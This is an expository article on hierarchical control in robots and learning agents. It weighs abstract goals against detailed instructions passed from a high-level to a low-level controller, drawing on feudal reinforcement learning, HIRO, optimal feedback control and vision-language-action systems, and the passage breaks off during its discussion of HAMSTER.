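# How much a high-level controller should specify: abstract goals, detailed instructions and override in hierarchical control

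## Two controllers and the signal between them

Hierarchical control divides a control system into levels. A high-level controller decides what should happen, usually slowly and with wide information about the task and the surroundings. A low-level controller turns each decision into movement, usually fast and with its own readings from the body. Many robots and learning agents have this layout. The idea is much older in neurology, where John Hughlings Jackson was describing the nervous system as a hierarchy of three levels by the 1870s. The alternative is a flat controller, a single rule that maps sensor readings directly to motor commands. Unlike a flat controller, a hierarchy needs a signal from the upper level to the lower one. This signal may be an abstract goal, such as a place to reach, or a detailed instruction, such as the force at every joint.

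Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, asked where between these extremes the signal should lie. Their review compares brains with artificial controllers and raises the question in a short passage on how the regions of either one communicate. They left three problems open. The first was whether the signals should have a prescribed meaning. The second was whether the signal should serve as one more input to the lower level or scale that level's internal activity up and down. The third was how to balance goals that specify behaviour only in part against rich instructions that specify it precisely. "Too intense micromanagement makes the function of a low-level system redundant", they wrote, yet they thought the upper level might sometimes do well to override the lower one entirely. The matter is still open in robotics. Frey, Mattamala and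 colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, describe the best interfaces between a robot's components, and even the need for any, as a subject of active debate.

### Two policies

A policy is a rule, today often a trained neural network, that maps observations to actions. A two-level system has two of them. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, set them out as follows. The high-level policy takes the overall task *l* and an observation, and outputs a subtask, plan or goal *g*. The low-level policy then picks an action *a* from *g* and an observation. If the two levels may observe different things, $o_H$ and $o_L$, this becomes

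$$g \sim \pi_H(g \mid o_H, l), \qquad a \sim \pi_L(a \mid o_L, g)$$

where the sign ∼ means that the policy gives probabilities and the system draws from them. The upper level of their robot arm is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The lower level is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a text command and produces robot actions. Nothing in the notation restricts *g*, which could equally be a sentence, a point on the floor, a list of forces or a string of numbers that no one has named. The letters vary between papers. In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, *g* stands for the final goal of the task and *ω* for the signal.

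A signal normally outlasts a single action. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*, worked with simulated animals whose upper level issues a new signal every *K* steps. The signal in force at step *t* is the one from step

$$\tau(t) = \lfloor (t-1)/K \rfloor K + 1$$

With *K* = 10, the low-level controller acts ten times on the signal from step 1 and gets the next one at step 11. It reads its sensors at every step, so it can still adjust between signals. In this feedback loop, an action changes the body and its surroundings, new observations measure the change, and the next action takes account of it. Both levels run such loops, at different speeds. For legged robots, Frey and colleagues give typical rates of 200 to 1,000 times a second (hertz, Hz) for motor control, 50 to 200 Hz for walking, and under 30 Hz for planning and navigation.

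### What each level observes

Merel and colleagues use the term information factorization for sending different information to different parts of a system. They reason that a module with fewer inputs can learn from less experience, and that a module that never receives some context cannot come to depend on it, so it remains usable when that context changes. The four-legged robot in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2019) is a clear example. Its high-level policy receives only the robot's position and the direction it faces. Its low-level policy receives the body's tilt, how fast the tilt is changing, the state of a rhythm generator for each leg, and the high-level policy's signal. It uses these to compute positions for eight motors.

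Factorization already narrows the choice of signal. An upper level without access to the joint angles cannot prescribe torques well, and a lower level with no information about the door cannot find it from the word "door" alone.

Partial autonomy is the ability of a low-level controller to produce useful behaviour with no input from above. One of the animals that Heess and colleagues simulated was a six-link snake. Its low-level controller received only proprioceptive readings (readings from the body itself), such as joint angles and the speed of each segment. They trained it together with a temporary high-level controller, which also received the position of a target, and then removed the high-level controller. Without any signal, the snake swam nearly straight. With random signals, renewed every ten steps, it swam along varied but coherent paths, whereas random noise fed directly to the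 motors hardly moved it. Heess and colleagues then froze the low-level controller and attached new high-level controllers for other tasks, including one that steered through a canyon with a ten-pixel depth camera.

Factorization and autonomy depend on each other here. The snake could swim alone because the information that swimming requires went to its lower level.

### Reward and demonstration

Engineers can write a controller by hand, but most of the controllers in this debate come from training. In reinforcement learning a controller tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

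$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor *γ* is usually a little below 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

The training reward also determines what a signal requires of the low-level controller. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, gave a four-legged robot a target position and the time left to reach it. The task reward came only in the last second of a six-second trial and was proportional to 1/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the distance to the target in metres. A robot that stopped half a metre away still earned 80 per cent of the maximum. Small penalties discouraged collisions and violent movements, but no term favoured a particular path or gait. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal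 Locomotion*, instead commanded a velocity and rewarded the robot at every step for matching it. Their main term was exp(−*e*²/0.25), where *e* is the error in horizontal velocity in metres per second, so an error of half a metre per second reduced that term to 37 per cent of its maximum. Both commands consist of a few numbers, but the first robot was rewarded mainly for where it ended up and the second for how it moved at every step.

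Imitation replaces the reward with demonstrations. It usually takes the form of behavioural cloning, in which the policy learns to reproduce the action that a demonstrator took for each observation. Merel and colleagues point out that this generally requires demonstrations on the learner's own body, for instance by remote control. VLAs learn this way from recordings with text labels, and if the labels are few and formulaic, the VLA can follow only a similarly narrow range of commands.

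Training and feedback are easy to confuse because both respond to results. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, distinguishes them by what changes. During execution, a new observation can change the next action without changing the model's parameters, whereas training changes the parameters and therefore later decisions.

### Four signals for one walk

Suppose an operator tells a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg to go to a door four metres away. The high-level controller could send any of four signals.

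It could send the destination. In the format of Rudin and colleagues that is three coordinates and the time remaining, or four numbers for a walk of six seconds. (The robot has to keep re-expressing the target relative to its own body as it moves, but this involves no new decision.)

The high-level controller could send a heading and a speed. The usual command specifies forward speed, turning rate and sometimes sideways speed. *PoliMop* (2026), a motion planning method for mobile robots, uses forward speed and turning rate in most cases. The high-level controller has to revise these numbers as the robot rounds obstacles and nears the door, at rates up to the 30 Hz typical of planning modules.

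The high-level controller could send footstep positions. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) built a planner that picks footholds and a low-level controller that steps on them, issuing new joint commands every hundredth of a second. The low-level controller receives the next two footholds for each foot, a total of 24 coordinates. Their training course has ten stepping stones and lasts 4.2 seconds, so a robot that completes it reaches about 2.4 new stones a second.

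Finally, the high-level controller could send joint torques, the turning forces at the motors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a network that outputs twelve torques 200 times a second. A high-level controller that did the same would leave little beneath it except motor electronics.

| Signal | Numbers in each message | Messages per second | Numbers per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination and time | 4 | one per six-second walk | under 1 |
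| Heading and speed | 3 | up to 30 | up to 90 |
| Footstep positions | 24 | about 2.4 | about 57 |
| Joint torques | 12 | 200 | 2,400 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they depend on engineering choices. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) gives 1,000 Hz as an example of the rate a torque policy needs, which would raise the last figure to 12,000. It gives 50 Hz for a policy that sends target joint positions to a simple tracking rule, which computes the torques. For twelve motors, that is 600 numbers a second.

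The count separates the extremes by a factor of several thousand, but it ranks the cases in between poorly. Footsteps can take fewer numbers to send than heading and speed, even though a velocity command leaves open where every foot will land. The true figure for footsteps is lower still, because half of each message repeats footholds that the low-level controller already has. The count works even less well for the controller in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026). Its learned upper level sends 25 numbers at 100 Hz, covering body motion, forces at the feet, foothold offsets, body height and the pace of the gait. That is 2,500 numbers a second, slightly more than the torque policy sends, but the 500 Hz layer below still has to time the steps, place the feet and work out how the whole body will produce the forces.

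### Four ways in which a signal can be specific

"More detailed" therefore covers several different things, and a designer can change one of them without the others.

Signals differ most obviously in which variables they fix. A destination fixes where the walk ends, while a velocity also fixes how the body travels. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues distinguish more finely between commands to a robot arm. Their "point" and "gripper trace" both consist of pixel coordinates in the camera image, but the point marks a place that matters to the task, such as the carrot to grasp, while the trace lists the positions through which the gripper must pass. One signal can also combine different levels of detail. *STRIDER* (2026) describes a humanoid controller that takes fifteen numbers: three for velocity, four for the body's height and posture, and eight for two footholds.

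Tasks also differ in how precisely the robot must reach its target. Rudin and colleagues counted a target as reached if the robot finished within half a metre of it. Kim and colleagues' robot landed on average 5.3 centimetres from its footholds in real trials, and an error of half a metre on a narrow stepping stone would have made it fall. The tolerance can be set in the reward instead of the signal, as with the velocity term above, where a small deviation loses little of the reward and a large one loses nearly all of it.

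Signals also differ in how often the high-level controller renews them. The interval may be fixed, as with the ten steps of the simulated snake. It may instead depend on an event. In the system of Kim and colleagues, the target advances once a front or rear foot has rested on its foothold for 0.06 seconds. The high-level controller may also choose the interval itself, as in the 2019 quadruped, whose upper level outputs a duration with each signal. The most general treatment is the option. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines an option as a low-level policy, a rule for the states in which it may start, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. When the option stops, control returns to the high-level policy. Frequent renewal makes even a vague signal more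 controlling, because a high-level controller that moves the destination thirty times a second is in effect steering.

The last difference is whether people define the signal's meaning or training produces it. A speed in metres per second has the same meaning for the engineer and both controllers. A latent code is a vector of numbers whose meaning comes only from training. The upper level of the 2019 quadruped sends such a code, with every entry between −1 and 1. An engineer has to watch the robot to find out what a given value does. Merel and colleagues warned that learned signals will not necessarily be interpretable unless the training encourages it. A latent code also makes detail hard to measure from outside, because ten unnamed numbers might encode a destination or most of a movement. Klissarov and colleagues list other forms the signal can take, including the index of a skill in a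 fixed set, a goal, a piece of program code and a sentence.

### Four positions

Researchers have given four broad answers to the 2019 question. The first is that the high-level controller should pass goals and leave the means to the low-level controller, which gets information about the body soonest and most directly. The second is that it should pass details, such as a path or a motion, because the low-level controller may lack the information or skill to work them out from a goal alone. The third is to prescribe neither and let training find a code that suits both levels. The fourth is to vary the detail with the situation. This requires a low-level controller with high steerability, meaning that it reliably follows a wide range of commands, from "put the carrot in the pot" down to "move left".

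## The case for passing goals and leaving the means to the lower level

Passing goals leaves the low-level controller free to respond to problems that arise between signals from the high-level controller. If a robot's foot slips, for example, the low-level controller measures the slip first. If it has been given a place to reach, it can respond in any way that still gets the robot there, but if it has been given a list of joint angles, most useful responses would depart from the instruction.

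Passing goals should also make learning easier at both levels. A high-level controller has fewer options to compare when it chooses a room to reach than when it chooses a sequence of motor commands. A low-level controller that can reach any room remains useful for tasks that nobody had in mind during its training.

A goal can leave the means open and still be exact to the millimetre, and it can include a deadline or a limit on force. The strongest version of this position is that the signal should specify whatever the task requires and leave everything else to the lower level.

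### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes a learning system modelled on a medieval estate. Each controller, called a manager, sets tasks for the controller below it, leaves it to choose the means, and rewards or punishes the result. Each manager is in turn subject to the one above it.

Under reward hiding, a low-level controller earns its reward by fulfilling the command it received, whether or not this helped with the overall task. If the command is to move to the north-east quarter of a maze, the controller earns its full reward for getting there even if the prize is elsewhere, and earns nothing if it stumbles on the prize in the south-west instead. This lets the lower level learn from mistaken commands, so it can become good at crossing the maze before the agent has ever found the prize.

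Information hiding, an early and strict case of information factorization, gives each level only as much detail as its own choices require. A low-level controller does not receive the larger command that its manager is trying to fulfil. The manager receives no record of the steps taken below, only whether they fulfilled the command and at what cost.

Dayan and Hinton tried the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, with a manager for every region. A manager in the middle of the hierarchy had five commands. Four sent the agent north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, and the fifth ordered a search for the goal inside the current region. The top level could only order a search, because it had no neighbouring region, and the bottom level could only move.

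Each manager learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action turns out in each state, measured here by path length. A manager given the command "south" compared the commands it could issue from the agent's current location, usually picked the one with the shortest estimated path out to the south, and passed it down, where it became part of the next manager's state. The chain ended in a step of one square. A manager revised its estimates only when the levels below had done what it ordered, since otherwise it would have credited a command with a move that the command did not cause.

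The feudal system was slower than flat Q-learning at first. It wasted many early moves because they did not carry out the higher command, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong regions. After that, it learned the way to the goal much faster than the flat learner. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was again slow at first because it kept searching the old location, but it then explored efficiently because its lower levels could already get around the maze. Tests on mazes of different sizes suggested that the advantage appears sooner in more complex mazes.

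The flat learner had learned the way to one target, while the feudal system had also learned moves that the current goal did not need, such as going east from one quarter of the maze to another. These reusable skills are the main benefit of passing goals that the experiment showed. The drawback is that every low-level controller must learn to fulfil every command its manager might issue, sensible or not, so Dayan and Hinton recommended the method mainly for settings where the tasks change. The way the regions divided the maze also made some routes longer than necessary. Hiding information from the manager can do more harm. The agent's future depends on its exact square, so a manager that receives only the region may lack the information it needs to choose well. Dayan and Hinton warned that this could make a problem insoluble.

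Dayan and Hinton also put little effort into tuning the learning settings and asked readers to interpret the curves with care. Their experiment compared a hierarchy that passes goals with no hierarchy at all, so it doesn't show how a hierarchy that passes details would have done. They describe one such system, by J. W. Jameson and also from 1992, in which the upper level sent reference trajectories and the lower level's reward depended on its squared deviation from them. That system learned to keep a pole balanced for long periods.

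### Goals as vectors

In a maze, a manager can pick its goal from a short list of regions. A video game screen, or a body with a dozen joints, has too many states to list. Researchers therefore represented the goal as a vector, a point or direction in a space of states, and gave it to a single low-level network as an extra input. Because similar vectors tend to produce similar behaviour, such a network can often follow goals that were absent from its training. Two systems from 2017 and 2018 show the main variants. Both are now part of the field's history, but their rewards clearly define what it means to follow a goal.

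Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play Atari games from the screen image. The high-level network compressed the image into a vector *s*, the latent state, and output a goal *g*, which was a direction in the same space. The low-level network chose the moves. It earned a reward for shifting the latent state in the direction of the goal:

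$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a||b|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. With *c* = 10, the reward is the average cosine between each of the last ten goals and the change in state since the network issued that goal. If the goal is (1, 0) and the state has changed by (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6. A change of (6, 8) is twice as large but gives the same cosine, because the cosine depends only on direction.

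Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred to set goals as directions because a low-level network can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction also applies in many places. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, one fixed goal made the agent swim up for air.

The high-level network learned from the game's score alone. When a stretch of play went better than expected, training shifted the goal towards the direction in which the state had actually moved. Vezhnevets and colleagues deliberately blocked error signals from the low-level network to the high-level one. They argued that training the two as a single network would have reduced the goals to internal variables with no meaning of their own. The single-network version did markedly worse when they tested it.

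Their best-known result was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent must do many things correctly before it scores at all. The two-level agent solved the first room in fewer than 200 million steps of training and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat recurrent network with about the same number of parameters took more than 300 million steps to solve that room, then made no further progress until about 900 million. On *Frostbite* the two-level agent beat the others by a factor of seven, but the flat network did better on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. Vezhnevets and colleagues attributed the *Seaquest* and *Breakout* results to long-term planning mattering little in those games.

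They also tested a strict form of the feudal principle of reward hiding, in which the low-level network earned reward only for following goals. This worked better than the other reduced versions but worse than the full system, in which the low-level network also received the game's own reward. In another test, they took agents trained to repeat each action four times and retrained them to choose a new action at every step. The two-level agent carried its skill over in every game they tried, whereas the flat network benefited in only one. One would expect this if the goals describe changes in the game and leave the timing of button presses to the lower level.

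Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the learned space and the cosine. Their system, HIRO, uses the body's own measurements as the space of goals. The goal is a desired change in those measurements, so the target is the current state plus the goal, and the low-level policy loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target after each action:

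$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Suppose a robot stands at (0, 0) and its goal is (3, 4). If its next step takes it to (0, 1), it is 4.2 units from the target and its reward is −4.2. The system then rewrites the goal as (3, 3), which keeps the target in the same place until the high-level policy issues a new goal. Unlike the cosine, this reward depends on how far the robot has travelled, and it is highest at the target, where the low-level policy should stop.

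HIRO trains both levels at once and reuses saved experience, but the low-level policy keeps changing, so the upper level's old records soon become misleading. Early in training, the goal "two metres forward" might make the robot shuffle half a metre to the left. The record then links that goal to a shuffle, although the improved low-level policy would now walk forward. HIRO corrects such records by keeping the actions and relabelling the goal with whichever of ten candidates would make the current low-level policy most likely to repeat those actions. The candidates are the original goal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. In the example, the new label would probably be close to "half a metre left".

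Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged "ant". The ant reached the end of a maze in 99 per cent of trials. It succeeded in 92 per cent when it had to push a block out of its way, and in 66 per cent when it had to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. A flat policy made almost no progress on these tasks. Without the correction, the system still did quite well on the easier tasks but fell behind on the two with blocks. Replacing the distance reward with a cosine reward cut success to 16, 6 and 7 per cent on the three tasks, and using a learned goal space cut it to zero on all three. The researchers rebuilt these two features of FeUdal Networks inside their own system because the original code was not available. They credit HIRO's use of raw measurements as goals, which gives the low-level policy a usable reward from the first step of training, before a learned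 goal space becomes meaningful.

HIRO's success only partly supports the case for abstract goals. Its target covers the position and orientation of the torso and every limb, so it leaves the path open but prescribes a complete pose at the end, which is more than "go round the block" requires. The results support leaving out the motor commands, but they offer little evidence on how many features of the outcome a goal should fix.

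### The minimum intervention principle

Another argument for passing goals comes from the study of movement and concerns how a controller should respond to disturbances. Optimal feedback control is a mathematical theory for finding the rule from sensor readings to motor commands that minimizes an expected penalty, usually a mixture of task error and effort, given noise and delay. It does not require a planned trajectory. Controllers derived this way follow the minimum intervention principle, correcting a deviation only if it interferes with the task.

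A small example shows why. Two joints have positions *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the task is to make them sum to 10. The high-level controller could send the sum as a goal, or it could send a plan, say (5, 5). The low-level controller changes the positions by *u*₁ and *u*₂, and the cost is

$$J = (x_1 + u_1 + x_2 + u_2 - 10)^2 + r\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2)$$

where *r* is the price of effort. The commands that minimize it are

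$$u_1 = u_2 = -\frac{x_1 + x_2 - 10}{2 + r}$$

Both commands depend only on the sum. Suppose a push moves the joints from (5, 5) to (6, 4). The sum is still 10, so the goal-driven controller does nothing. A controller that tracks each joint's planned position finds an error of 1 in each and moves both back, which takes an effort of 1² + 1² = 2 and leaves the sum unchanged.

The tracker's corrections can also make the result worse. In muscles, random error grows with the strength of the command. If that error is typically a tenth of each command, the tracker's two corrections add an error of about 0.14 to a sum that was exactly right. A different push, to (6, 5), does move the sum off target. If effort is penalized only lightly, the goal-driven controller splits the correction equally between the joints, while the tracker applies all of it to the first.

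| Position after the push | Controller | Commands | Effort | Typical error added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | goal-driven | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 4) | tracks (5, 5) | −1, +1 | 2 | 0.14 |
| (6, 5) | goal-driven | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| (6, 5) | tracks (5, 5) | −1, 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Over many repetitions, the goal-driven controller lets the joints drift along the line where the sum is 10 but keeps them close to that line. A controller that suppresses this harmless drift has to issue more commands, and the noise in those commands adds error to the sum. People's movements often show the same pattern, varying more in directions that don't affect the goal than in directions that do, though this is separate from the evidence from spinal cord and cortex.

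If the low-level controller can work from a goal, the goal is a better instruction than even the best trajectory a planner could derive from it. The argument therefore holds whether or not (5, 5) was a good plan.

The principle holds only under certain conditions. If the task is to trace a given curve, every deviation matters and the optimal controller becomes a tracker. If the sensors are very noisy or very late, the controller comes close to playing back a fixed sequence of commands. The cost function must also include everything that matters. If (6, 4) had brought the first joint near its mechanical limit, doing nothing would have been a mistake, because the goal left out that limit. Some behaviour also can't be expressed by any available goal, which is the main argument for sending detailed instructions.

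The example has a single controller, whereas in a hierarchy we must also decide where to put the cost function. In one proposal for hierarchical movement control, the low level extracts the features that matter to the task (here, the sum) and reports them to the high level. The high level sends back desired changes in those features, and the low level turns them into muscle commands. In models, this performs close to optimally with a fraction of the computation. The high level's signal is then a goal in the strict sense, since it concerns the sum and leaves the individual joints to the low level.

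### Sentences as goals

In many current robots, the upper level passes goals as short pieces of text. *Hi Robot*, by Shi, Ichter and colleagues, describes one such system from the company Physical Intelligence. A person gives a request such as "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich?", and a VLM uses the camera images to write a command like "pick up one slice of bread". A VLA called π0 carries out the command. The VLM writes a new command every second, or immediately if the person speaks. The command leaves the grasp and the arm's path to the VLA, which also receives the camera images and joint positions.

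To train the lower level, Shi and colleagues recorded people operating the robots by remote control and cut the recordings into labelled skills of one to three seconds. They had very few examples of people talking to the robot, which they needed to train the upper level, so they gave another VLM the images and label for each skill and asked it to invent a request that could have led to that skill. For the label "pick up the lettuce", it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" They then trained the high-level policy to predict the label from the request.

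They tested the system on clearing a table, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials for each method on each task. An evaluator who did not know which method was running scored how often the chosen steps matched the person's intention and what share of the objects ended up in the right place. A flat VLA trained on the same invented conversations trailed Hi Robot by an average of 34 per cent on one measure and 19 per cent on the other. It often went back to clearing everything off the table when the person had asked it to clear only some of the objects.

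Shi and colleagues also replaced the upper level and kept the lower one unchanged. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, command accuracy was more than 40 per cent lower on average. GPT-4o misidentified objects, told the robot to pick something up while its gripper was full, and once produced the command "pick up bermuda triangle". When a human expert typed the commands, the VLA carried them out almost without fault. This strongly supports passing goals in these tasks, because short sentences gave the lower level enough information to do its part, and most of the failures came from choosing the wrong sentence.

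However, some of Hi Robot's training labels specify small corrective motions, such as "move the right arm to the left", rather than goals. Shi and colleagues also point out that the upper level is unnecessary for simple, familiar tasks, since the person's words can go directly to the VLA. They suggested merging the two levels into one model that separates the roles only while it runs. Physical Intelligence did this in 2025 with π0.5, a single network that first writes the next subtask in words and then produces the movements for it.

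Google DeepMind's robots have a similar division. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that observes the room, plans the steps, coordinates with a VLA and tracks progress until the task is complete. The tasks last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The VLM and VLA presumably communicate in sentences. Parada quotes a command to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. Apptronik's Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and places it. The command specifies an object and a destination, and the VLA has to supply movements for the entire body, including, in some versions, a hand with 22 degrees of freedom.

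The newest release, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out in November 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's results. On more than 200 real tasks, success rates rose by 30 to 100 per cent over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the line required and sorted them into containers. The ER model followed the overall workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line.

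These figures show that goal-passing works outside the laboratory. They are weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives, because neither company reports testing the same robot with more detailed signals.

### When the goals are bad

A low-level controller that reliably pursues the goals it is given will also pursue bad ones. Dayan and Hinton counted this as an advantage during training, because the lower level learns something from every command, but it is a weakness when the robot has a job to do. The objection to passing goals is that success then depends entirely on choosing them well, and good goals may be as hard to find as good movements.

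*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for this objection. The researchers began with LeWorldModel, a flat planner that compresses camera images into latent states and predicts how actions will change them. To reach a goal image, it searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted end state is closest to the image's latent state. Caselli and colleagues left this planner unchanged and added a high-level planner that plans in longer steps. The high-level planner searches over "macro-actions", each a compressed summary of a sequence of ordinary actions, and predicts the state after each one. The first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the original planner.

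Caselli and colleagues ran most of their tests on PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They varied the distance to the goal from 25 to 75 time steps and averaged over three random seeds. At 25 steps the flat planner succeeded in 94.0 per cent of trials, which left little room for improvement, and the hierarchy succeeded in 89.3 per cent. The simple version of the hierarchy also did worse than the flat planner at longer distances, where a hierarchy should help. They then replaced the generated subgoals at 50 steps with true future states from recorded trajectories. The hierarchy's success rate rose from 38.7 to 73.3 per cent, well above the flat planner's 52.7.

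| How the planner gets its subgoals | Success at 50 steps (%) | Success at 75 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No subgoals (flat planner) | 52.7 | 18.0 |
| Unrestricted search | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| Search near recorded behaviour | 48.7 | 32.7 |
| Search near recorded behaviour, all subgoals fixed at the start | 64.0 | 22.0 |
| True future states | 73.3 | – |

The same low-level planner, receiving the same kind of signal, gained almost 35 percentage points from better subgoals. Caselli and colleagues conclude that poor subgoals were the main cause of failure. With true macro-actions from the recordings, the high-level model's average squared error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. With the macro-actions that the search selected, the error was 0.347 for the first and only 0.011 for the second. They found that the search had selected combinations that brought the predicted end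 very close to the goal but made the first subgoal useless as a target. The model had been trained only on macro-actions that summarized real behaviour, but the search could try any vector of numbers, including many that corresponded to nothing the agent could do.

The remedy was to keep the search close to macro-actions from the training recordings. At 75 steps, this raised success to 32.7 per cent, 14.7 points above the flat planner. At 50 steps, it was not enough by itself, and the best result, 64.0 per cent, came from also choosing all the subgoals once, at the start, and working through them in order. Fixing the subgoals in this way hurt performance at 75 steps, where the system could no longer correct a poor early forecast.

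The objection is partly right. A poor choice of goals can make a hierarchy worse than a flat controller, and skill at the lower level cannot make up for it. But the remedy was to choose subgoals that the lower level had a realistic chance of reaching. These were still predicted states of the same kind, and the signals were no more detailed. The human expert in the Hi Robot tests made a similar improvement using ordinary sentences.

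The experiment provides only limited support for passing goals. A true future state comes from a trajectory that did reach the goal, so it carries information that no planner would have in advance, and 73.3 per cent is better read as a ceiling than as a forecast. The state also describes the entire scene, including the agent's position, so it specifies more than where the block should go. Caselli and colleagues used a small model and worked mainly on one task, and they note that another group obtained much better results on PushT with a larger model.

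A high-level controller that passes goals therefore needs some information about what the lower level can achieve, even if it needs none about how it achieves it. In Hi Robot, the two levels get this information only from what the training examples happen to contain. Shi and colleagues propose giving the high-level policy a measure of how well the low-level policy completes each command.

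## The case for detailed instructions

A low-level controller can reach its goal and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the four-legged robot is carrying a full cup of coffee to the door. It can meet the goal "be at the door in six seconds", but it may spill the coffee on the way. The high-level controller could add "without spilling" to the goal, but only if the signal has room for that requirement and the low-level controller has learned to walk without spilling. Otherwise, the high-level controller has to specify how the robot walks.

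Detailed instructions can express behaviour that a short list of goals leaves out. They can also pass on information that the low-level controller lacks and could not work out from a goal. And a person or a program can check a detailed plan before the movement starts.

### Behaviour that no goal can express

The researchers who built HIRO also worked out how much a limited vocabulary of goals can cost. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, consider a function that compresses each state into a few numbers, with goals as points in the compressed space. They write Ψ(*s*, *g*) for the behaviour that the low-level controller produces in state *s* when it receives goal *g*. A goal is then in effect a name for a behaviour, and some behaviours may have no name. The cost of the vocabulary is

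$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{s}\,\left[V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_{hier}}(s)\right]$$

Here *V* is the expected return from a state. The policy π* is the best one when every behaviour is available, and π*<sub>hier</sub> is the best one that can act only by naming goals. The "sup" means that the difference is taken at the state where it is largest.

In the simplest case, the high-level controller issues a goal at every step. For each action *a*, let φ(*s*, *a*) be a goal chosen to imitate the action's effect, and suppose the mismatch never exceeds ε:

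$$\sup_{s,a}\, D_{TV}\big(P(s'|s,a)\,\|\,P(s'|s,\Psi(s,\varphi(s,a)))\big) \le \epsilon$$

*P* gives the probabilities of the next state *s′*. *D*<sub>TV</sub>, the total variation distance, is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The theorem then limits the cost:

$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, R_{max}\, \epsilon$$

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, ignoring its sign. If some goal reproduces the effect of every action, ε is 0 and the vocabulary costs nothing, however small it is. If the coffee-carrying robot accepts only positions and always walks briskly, no goal reproduces the effect of a careful step, and ε is large.

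The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier is 19,800. Since returns lie between −100 and 100, no policy can lose more than 200, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. If each goal lasts *c* steps, the multiplier simplifies to 2γ*R*<sub>max</sub>/((1 − γ)(1 − γ<sup>*c*</sup>)), which is about 2,070 for ten steps. But the goals then have to reproduce the effects of every possible ten-step behaviour, which is a much stricter requirement.

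The theorem also guarantees only that a small mismatch causes a small loss. A large mismatch does no harm if the missing behaviour would have earned no extra reward. The theorem therefore supports detail only where the detail affects the reward. The accompanying experiments, on simulated ant mazes like HIRO's, even count against indiscriminate detail. Goals in a learned, compressed space performed nearly as well as goals that gave the ant's true coordinates. In all but the simplest maze, no alternative came close, including goals made of the entire raw observation. When the task was to push a block through a maze, the learned space gave the block's position more weight than the ant's.

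### Information that the low-level controller lacks

A low-level controller may never have encountered the object a goal names, or may have learned from too few examples to recognize it under different lighting.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HAMSTER*, designed a robot arm controller for this situation. Its upper level is a VLM with 13 billion parameters, which receives one camera image and a written task. It outputs a path across the image,

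$$p = [(x_t,\, y_t,\, \text{gripper open}_t)]_t$$

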